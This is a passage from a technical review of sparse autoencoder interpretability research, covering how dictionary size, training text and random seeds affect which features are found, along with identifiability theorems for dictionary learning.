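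The count of live latents is approximate for the largest dictionary, because some latents counted as dead may just be rare. A latent that is active at random on one token in 12 million has a 43 per cent chance of never being active in a sample of ten million tokens. The name counts also include some false matches, such as "lead" used as a verb.

If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* uses San Francisco to illustrate how many such concepts there may be. The largest dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so a full inventory would need at least a hundred times as many features. Chris Olah,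 who wrote the note, compares these rare features to dark matter and suggests they may be the vast majority of features.

### Curved features that take up latents

Splitting is most attractive when each new latent continues to reduce the error, as can happen with a curved feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents. If features are perpendicular and each latent serves only one of them, the total loss is

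Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to feature i and Lᵢ is the resulting loss on inputs that contain it. For a feature that is either absent or present at strength 1, the first latent removes all the reconstruction error and a second brings no benefit. If all features are like this, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common.

When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents, because each latent could cover a smaller arc and fewer had to be active at once. If the circle is common enough, adding a latent to it can reduce the loss more than giving one to a rare feature that has none.

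Suppose the ith most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on every feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, because the curved feature took up nearly all the other latents.

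It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. The gradual gains appeared when all points were the same distance from the origin. When the feature's strength also varied, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and see this result as the best argument against the problem occurring in real networks.

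They also looked for latents with almost identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, since many latents on one small curve should point in nearly the same direction, but they found few. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours were dead. Bhalla and colleagues observed dilution of curved features, but that doesn't show how many other features lose their latents.

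### The effect of the training text

Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs' data or the model's determined the frequency cut-off. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) separated the two by training two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on text from the Pile, a general text collection, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

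The researchers tested how well each SAE represented refusal. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. One latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated this direction better than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE. The chat-trained SAE's most important latent for the direction was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile-trained SAE's most important latent was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second most important was active on line breaks, often in chemistry texts.

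Each SAE explained about 81 per cent of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on and about 75 per cent on the other kind, so the chat-trained SAE was not better in general.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs for the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. The SAE's training text therefore mattered more than the version of the model. The experiment used one small model and only one SAE for each combination of model version and training text, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

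Training on specialised text has a similar effect in medicine. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text. The medical SAEs included latents for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, while examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and for "a" and "an".

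O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict what each SAE failed to reconstruct. If it can, the error probably contains linear features that the SAE missed. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer such features. Their advantage comes from only having to cover medical text, so it isn't evidence that they would do better on general text.

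The frequency calculation explains these results. If a medical feature of strength 1 is present on 0.1 per cent of general text and 5 per cent of medical text, the gain from giving it a latent is 0.001 when training on general text and 0.05 when training on medical text, even though the network and its features are the same.

### Missing latents and missing knowledge

The absence of a latent for a rare concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. A combination of broader latents can also identify a concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

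The frequency study suggests how weakly a missing latent counts as evidence that the model lacks a concept. Say a researcher is 90 per cent confident that a model represents a concept, and the concept is common enough that the SAE would have a 50 per cent chance of learning a latent for it if the model does. Failing to find one should lower the researcher's confidence only to about 82 per cent. If the chance of a latent was 5 per cent, the confidence should barely change. A missing latent is stronger evidence when the concept is common in the SAE's training text.

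A limited dictionary can miss features that matter for safety research, because dangerous behaviour may be rare in ordinary text. The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports a search for latents specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had few. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. A researcher relying on that dictionary might have underestimated what the model represented about biological weapons.

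Researchers who have labelled examples can avoid the dictionary by training a classifier directly on the activations. In a later comparison on synthetic biology texts, Anthropic found that such classifiers performed about as well as classifiers using SAE latents, even though the SAE had been trained on extra biology data. Direct classifiers don't help with concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

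### Adding targeted text

After finding so few relevant latents, Anthropic added synthetic texts about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. The new SAE had latents for more specific subjects, including modifying pathogens.

In the earlier example, suppose 5 per cent of the training text is now targeted, and the missing feature is present on 10 per cent of that text. The feature's overall frequency rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent, so giving it a latent gains 0.006. If the broad feature is still active on 10 per cent of all inputs, splitting it gains only 0.004, so the latent goes to the missing feature.

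Targeted text can be hard to collect. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a few examples, retrieve documents with similar meanings from a large collection, and continue training a general SAE on them. They tested this on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing latents that carried gender information should make it rely on profession instead. The table gives its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession it classified least accurately.

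| Latents used | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| All, then retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth, then retraining the classifier | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was small. With the full dictionary, retraining the classifier almost eliminated the difference. The researchers used labelled examples of all four combinations to choose which latents to remove, so the test was not fully unsupervised. Muhamed and colleagues note that poor starting examples can make the search miss relevant concepts.

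Continuing to train an SAE on narrow text can damage its general features. To avoid this, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original SAE unchanged and train a second one, with 1,024 latents, to reconstruct the original's errors on specialised text. Adding the two outputs raised explained variance on chemistry text, Russian text and United Nations debates by 8.5 to 59 per cent of its original value. The largest gain was on Russian, from 0.455 to 0.725 for an SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B. Results on general text changed by less than 1 per cent.

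Retraining the whole SAE on the debates gave a score of 0.850 there, compared with 0.774 for the separate SAE trained on the errors, but it reduced explained variance on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Adding 1,024 latents to the original SAE and training only those worked almost as well as the separate SAE, scoring 0.770 on the debates. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra latents and the specialised text, and little from training on the errors.

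### Changing the loss or the updates

Reweighting the loss can help rare features without a list of target concepts. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss with a tilted loss,

(1/t) log( mean of exp(tL) )

where L is the loss on one input. When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss of any input. For two inputs with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is 2.43 at t = 1 and 2.93 at t = 10.

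Tilting can change whether a latent splits the broad feature or represents the missing one. If the two features never occur together and there is no other error, the latent represents the missing feature once t exceeds about 2.4, because the few inputs containing that feature have much larger errors.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with a very large tilt had lower errors on rare tokens but a slightly higher average error. On physics texts, combining retrieval with tilting produced latents for more rare words than retrieval alone, and language models could describe the latents more accurately. The latents also tended to be broader, which makes them better for detecting a concept but worse for changing it precisely. A tilted loss gives more weight to any input with a large error, so it can also emphasise inputs that are unusual or hard to reconstruct for reasons unrelated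 to rare features.

A rare feature is slow to learn even when a latent is available for it. Ordinary training averages updates over inputs, so a feature active on 0.1 per cent of inputs contributes to a hundredth as many updates as one active on 10 per cent. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a rule that compensates for frequency, and prove that common and rare features then have the same local learning rate.

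On artificial data, the method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms, and needed fewer training samples than the comparison SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it kept improving at detecting labelled concepts as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other designs largely levelled off. The method also replaces the one-pass encoder with a repeated search for each code, so the learning rule may not explain all of the gain on Gemma. Faster learning also does not remove the competition for latents, because the rule still minimises an average over inputs.

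## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Two training runs of the same SAE on the same activations, differing only in the random seed that sets the starting weights, find some but not all of the same features. Published figures for the overlap range from under 2 per cent to over 80 per cent, depending on the SAE, the training recipe and the definition of a match.

The differences in earlier sections mostly came from changing the method, for example by enlarging the dictionary. Changing only the random seed can also change the features. A difference between two methods is therefore informative only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of one method. Leask and colleagues' comparison of dictionary sizes met this standard, since SAEs of equal size matched far more closely than SAEs of different sizes.

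Training SAEs from the same seed can make their features look more reproducible than they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar latents in neighbouring layers may therefore partly reflect the SAEs' shared starting weights.

### Two runs that differ only in the seed

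An SAE's latents have no meaningful order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent a₁ in one SAE has a similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂ in the other, while a₂ has 0.85 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with its nearest neighbour b₁ leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65.

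Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents twice, once by encoder row and once by atom. A latent counted as shared if both pairings chose the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

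The share of latents without a counterpart in another run fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in a second run had a similarity of about 0.1. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

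The overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between runs, because it is worse in sparser SAEs, which overlapped more.

### Why other measurements are more favourable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much better agreement is possible. They score two dictionaries by the average similarity of their paired atoms,

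(1/m) Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ in the best pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

The average similarity and the share of pairs above a cut-off can give quite different impressions. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half pass a cut-off of 0.7. That does not explain the whole gap. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of their atoms had a recognisable partner.

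Training runs agree more often when the comparison ignores the encoder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured agreement with and without the encoder in SAEs for images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 per cent of the atoms had a similarity above 0.7 with an atom from another run, but under 2 per cent of the latents met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

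Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, a different part of the network and, for each design, the settings that gave the highest agreement. They therefore measured the consistency a researcher can achieve by tuning for it (0.80), while Paulo and Belrose measured a larger SAE without such tuning (42 per cent).

The studies also disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The ranking may depend on the network or the training recipe. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, ReLU was more stable but had worse reconstruction at similar sparsity.

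The amount of training data matters more for agreement than for reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but shared only 2 per cent of its latents by the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29 per cent. In two of the three example pairs they print, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree less.

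A higher percentage of shared latents can also come from a smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M. The shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the latents died. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

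### Latents that almost always or almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other runs contained a match for each latent, meaning a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent had a match in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

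Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing them hardly affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the difference in frequency. Song and colleagues also found that rarer latents were less consistent, with an average similarity across runs of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. The rare features that a limited dictionary tends to leave out are therefore also the least likely to reappear in a second run.

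The atoms of the unstable latents still spanned nearly the same lower-dimensional space in each run, although their individual directions differed. In a plane, for instance, one run may place three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No atom has a similarity above 0.5 with any atom from the other run, yet both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small space is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not cause all the instability in language models.

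Spare latents can also make runs disagree. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial features, the best 80 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95. Agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because they used the spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that the SAE has too many latents or too few.

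### Tying atoms to the data

Researchers can also improve agreement by restricting where atoms may lie. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes making every atom a weighted average of activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so that each atom lies in the convex hull of the data. In the toy layer, with points at (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the hull is the triangle between them. "Music", "French" and "French music" are still possible atoms, but "French minus music", at (−1,1), is excluded because it lies outside the triangle.

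Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the method first summarises them as 32,000 k-means centroids and averages those. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance from its average. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89 per cent of the variance. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method with a similar constraint, was just as stable but explained only 55 per cent.

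Part of this gain may not come from runs finding more of the same features. Judging by the paper's figures, a single direction accounts for about 17 per cent of the archetypal atoms' total squared length, compared with under 1 per cent for TopK. Atoms that share a large component look similar even when they represent different things. The published code also starts each atom at a particular centroid, so runs that use the same centroids begin with the same dictionary.

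The archetypal SAE did better on a test that does not depend on agreement between runs. The researchers made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. Accuracy was about 95 per cent for the archetypal SAE and about 82 per cent for TopK. But the constraint uses k-means, which favours frequent activations, so a rare feature may have no centroid near it.

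### Identical dictionaries with different codes

Two runs can learn the same atoms but activate different latents on the same text, just as (1,1) had two equally good codes in the earlier four-atom dictionary. Nelson and colleagues extend this from single points to whole encoders. For a dictionary like this one, expressing any encoder's reconstruction of each input with the alternative atoms gives another continuous encoder. The new encoder has the same error and the same limit on active latents, but activates different ones.

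Their measurements show that codes can be much less stable than atoms in practice. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, paired atoms had an average similarity of 0.81. To compare codes, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. This overlap was 0.40, so the runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents.

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to stable codes and change the SAE to address each one.

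ReLU and TopK allow only positive coefficients, so the dictionary needs two atoms, d and −d, to represent a direction and its opposite. This breaks the assumptions of the classical theory. AbsTopK fixes the problem by keeping the k numbers furthest from zero, whatever their sign. From (2.0, −1.5, 0.9) with k = 2, TopK keeps 2.0 and 0.9, while AbsTopK keeps 2.0 and −1.5. But in the toy layer, AbsTopK again allows the alternative dictionary of "music" and "French music".

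Overlap between atoms is another obstacle. The restricted isometry property limits it by requiring that decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If this condition holds for codes with up to 2k active atoms and δ is below 1, no vector has two different codes that each use k atoms. Suppose z and z′ each use k atoms and rebuild the same vector. Their difference uses at most 2k atoms, and D(z − z′) is zero. The left-hand inequality then implies that z − z′ is zero, so the two codes are the same. The four-atom dictionary fails the condition because the difference between its two codes for (1,1) is nonzero but decodes to zero.

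Nobody can check every combination of atoms in a dictionary of thousands. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for combinations that occur together in the codes of pairs of real inputs, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property. During training, they take the 2k atoms with the largest raw numbers on an input and add a penalty that, for atoms of length 1, equals

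(1/2k) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The penalty is zero if these atoms are all perpendicular. For two atoms with a similarity of 0.8, it is 0.64.

They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction error is low and their latents occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. While verifying the proof in the Lean proof checker, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and strengthened it. Because of the variety requirement, the theorem does not cover some hierarchies, such as a dictionary in which a "comma" latent is active only when a "punctuation" latent is also active.

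The remaining obstacle is the one-pass encoder, which may not find the best code even when the dictionary is good. The multistep encoder revises its code five times, each time using the current code to adjust the raw numbers for the next one.

### What the identifiable SAE gains

Nelson and colleagues call AbsTopK with the overlap penalty an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The table adds their changes one at a time. The artificial data came from 4,096 randomly chosen directions.

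| Version | Artificial data: atom similarity | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia 160M: atom similarity | Pythia 160M: code overlap | Pythia 160M: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| iSAE with multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full design is almost perfectly stable. The data favoured it, because the true coefficients could be negative and a TopK SAE of the same size had too few atoms to represent both signs. The results also confirm that the encoder was an obstacle, since replacing the AbsTopK encoder with a slower search for each code raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing the dictionary.

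On Pythia, AbsTopK gave the most stable codes, and adding the overlap penalty made them less stable. On DINOv2, the penalty improved stability, raising the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The multistep encoder had the lowest error on both networks but was less stable than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is probably optimisation, meaning that training does not reliably reach the same solution.

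### How training gets stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a small example of how this can happen. Suppose the network has two features, (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur together, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The correct dictionary has zero error. But suppose training reaches a state where the first latent has the encoder row (1,1) and the atom (½,½), and the second is dead, with an encoder row of zeros.

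The first latent is active at strength 1 on both features and reconstructs each as (½,½), for a total squared error of 1. No small change lowers this error, because a single latent can't represent two perpendicular features any better and the second latent's raw activation stays too small for it to be selected. The second latent therefore never contributes to the reconstruction and receives no training signal.

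Tang and colleagues call such states spurious partial minima. In a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the error, as long as each latent stays active on the same features. Suppose the features are divided among the latents so that at least one latent gets several. Tang and colleagues prove that every such division has a spurious partial minimum, provided some encoder can produce it. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and only one of these keeps them all separate. The encoder condition rules out some of the others, but a large dictionary can still have a vast number of spurious partial minima.

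The starting weights influence which trap, if any, a run ends in. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE objective. But the theorem shows only that the traps exist, not how often training ends in one, and training may be able to escape some of them by changing the encoder and decoder together. The theorem also uses an approximation that is accurate only when inputs rarely contain more than one feature, a condition that doesn't fit language model activations well.

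Restarting dead latents can free a stuck training run. When Tang and colleagues did this in an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, training reached a lower error. They also show that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, several solutions can have zero error, including some whose directions match none of the true features. Two runs can therefore both reach zero error and still learn different features, so better optimisation would not remove every disagreement between runs.

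### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Checking stability helps researchers detect features that depend on chance, but not errors that a method produces in every run.

Research on clustering showed earlier that a stable result can be wrong, when statisticians proposed choosing the number of clusters that gives the most stable result. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes data with three clusters, two of which are close together. If k-means with two centroids finds the solution with the lowest error, it always merges the close pair, so its answer is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) states more generally that, with enough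 data, the stability of a method that minimises an objective depends only on whether that objective has one best solution or several.

Different runs can also find different atoms in the toy layer when the SAE has two latents and only one can be active at a time. The best solution found earlier tilted the "music" atom towards "French", but tilting the "French" atom towards "music" is equally good.

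If texts about music alone become twice as common, the tie breaks. Tilting the "music" atom now leaves an error of at least 0.59, while tilting the "French" atom leaves only 0.38. Every run that finds the lowest error therefore learns a correct "music" atom and the same mixed atom, (0.53, 0.85), in place of "French". These runs agree perfectly. The mixed atom has a similarity of 0.85 with the true "French" direction, so it would pass as correct with a cut-off of 0.7.

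## When is there only one correct set of features?

If a sparse dictionary's atoms occur in varied enough combinations and don't overlap too much, every method that rebuilds the data exactly, with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity, must find that dictionary. This theorem is the best argument against the view that the method determines the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* extends the argument to SAEs that are too small to represent everything, and its predictions mostly held in tests on two models. But the theory assumes that features are linear and that researchers set the sparsity correctly. The tests also did not use the kind of activations in which Leask and colleagues found no canonical units.

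### The classical theorem

Suppose every data vector is x = Dz, where D has m atoms and z uses at most k of them. Someone who sees only the vectors finds another dictionary, D′, which also has m atoms and also rebuilds every vector exactly with at most k of them. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that D′ must be the same as D if two conditions hold:

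- No vector has two different codes in D that each use at most k atoms. This is called the spark condition.
- The data include enough vectors from every combination of k atoms, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Two dictionaries count as "the same" here if they differ only in the order or scale of their atoms, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged. The theorem places no conditions on D′ or on the method that found it.

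Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a similar theorem in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer explain, the earlier proof also assumed that D′ satisfies the spark condition and that its codes are as varied as the original ones.

The proof is short when k is 1. Each data vector is then a multiple of one atom of D and also of one atom of D′, so every atom of D is parallel to an atom of D′. Two atoms of D can't be parallel to the same atom of D′, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. The m atoms of D therefore pair off with the m atoms of D′.

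For larger k, the proof compares the spaces that groups of atoms span. Suppose D has atoms for "music", "French" and "sport", k is 2, and the data include six vectors from each pair of atoms. The six vectors that combine "music" and "French" lie in one plane. D′ has only three pairs of atoms, so at least two of these vectors use the same pair. Two vectors in different directions determine a plane, so this pair of D′ spans the "music" and "French" plane. By the same reasoning, another pair of D′ spans the "music" and "sport" plane. The two planes meet only along the "music" direction, so the atom that the two pairs of D′ share must lie along that direction. D′ therefore contains "music", and the other two atoms follow in the same way.

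The toy layer in which "music" and "French music" were an alternative to "music" and "French" is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem requires k to be smaller than m, but the toy layer allows both of its atoms to be active at once.

### How much data the guarantee needs

An SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 32 has about 10⁹⁹ possible combinations of active latents, so no collection of text could produce them all. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments usually succeed with much less data than the theorem requires.

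*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) reduces the number of combinations needed. A set of combinations is sufficient if every atom occurs in the same number of combinations and is the only atom shared by all the combinations that contain it. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a four-by-four grid, the four rows and four columns are sufficient, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column. With these eight combinations instead of 1,820, the theorem needs about 44,000 vectors in total, compared with 13 million in the earlier version.

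The theorem also allows for noise and for some uncertainty about the number of atoms. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. If D′ has more atoms than D, the theorem still guarantees that it contains some of the true ones. In the grid example, a dictionary with 18 atoms must contain at least 14 of the original 16.

The number of atoms must be limited, because otherwise a dictionary could have one atom for every data vector. Researchers therefore still have to choose a dictionary size. The theorem shows that with a good enough choice and the right sparsity, there is only one solution. Any method that reconstructs the data within these limits has found that solution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

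### Atomic features

Jon Kleinberg, who proved the impossibility theorem for clustering, developed the atomic theory with Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. The two results do not conflict, because the clustering theorem applies only to methods that produce partitions.

The theory has a single postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that every activation vector is exactly Az(x), where A has M atoms and at most K features are active on any input, with non-negative strengths. The atoms must also satisfy

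‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every code v with up to 2K active atoms, where γ is a fixed positive number. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99, for example, are possible only if γ is at most 0.1.

The classical theorem compares dictionaries with the same size and sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a broader result for dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly and meet the same condition on overlap:

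- No such dictionary can have a lower limit on active atoms than K.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.
- If it has M atoms and uses at most K, it is the same as A.

If A has 1,000 atoms and K is 10, removing even one atom means some inputs need at least 20 atoms. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries with more than M atoms that use K or more at once.

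The proof of the second point connects each true atom to the atoms the alternative dictionary uses to rebuild it. If the alternative never needs 2K atoms at once, any group of true atoms is connected to at least as many alternative atoms. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, each true atom can then be paired with a different alternative atom, so the alternative has at least M atoms.

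The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur with varied strengths. The earlier example did not meet this condition. Colour and shape always had strength 1, so every blue square was the same point. Nine combined atoms could therefore replace the three colours and three shapes, using one active atom per input instead of two. If the strengths vary, blue squares fill part of a plane, and no finite set of atoms can rebuild them all with one active atom per input. For a blue square with "blue" at 1 and "square" at 0.5, the combined atom leaves a squared error of 0.125.

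### The recovery principle

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than a language model has features, and they don't reconstruct activations exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, about dictionaries with m < M atoms. It implies that as dictionaries get larger, they contain more of the most common true features.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary recovers feature i if

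pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that one atom points in nearly the same direction as the feature and that its latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

The theorem applies only to dictionaries that allow at most K active atoms, meet the overlap condition, and have an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. Every input must also contain exactly K features, with varied strengths, and no feature may almost always accompany another.

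The proof resembles the classical one. If a dictionary approximates all the inputs that contain a given set of K features, some K of its atoms must span nearly the same space as those features. When several of these spaces have only one true feature in common, a single learned atom must lie close to that feature.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the number of features that a dictionary of size m is guaranteed to recover grows as m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. The exponent approaches zero as α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, which may describe the frequencies of the concepts that Templeton and colleagues studied. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

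A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies. Each family has a broad feature and two narrow ones, and whenever the broad feature occurs, exactly one of the narrow ones occurs with it. A large enough dictionary then has a latent with nearly the right activation pattern for each of the three features. The directions are not unique, because subtracting some of the broad atom from a narrow atom and increasing the broad latent's activation to compensate leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But each latent is still active on the same inputs.

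This theorem is compatible with the earlier proof that absorption lets an SAE represent "short" with one latent instead of two. Feature strengths again explain the difference. In the absorption example, "starts with S" and "short" were equally strong, so the atoms s and (s + t)/√2 were sufficient. If the feature for "short" is twice as strong as the one for "starts with S", the activation is s + 2t, which these atoms can rebuild only with a negative coefficient for s. The theory also fixes the maximum number of active latents, so using one when two are allowed has no benefit.

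### Tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that SAEs should share features even if they differ in size or were trained on different texts, and that sufficiently large SAEs should contain both broad and narrow features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for use in search. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and k rose from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

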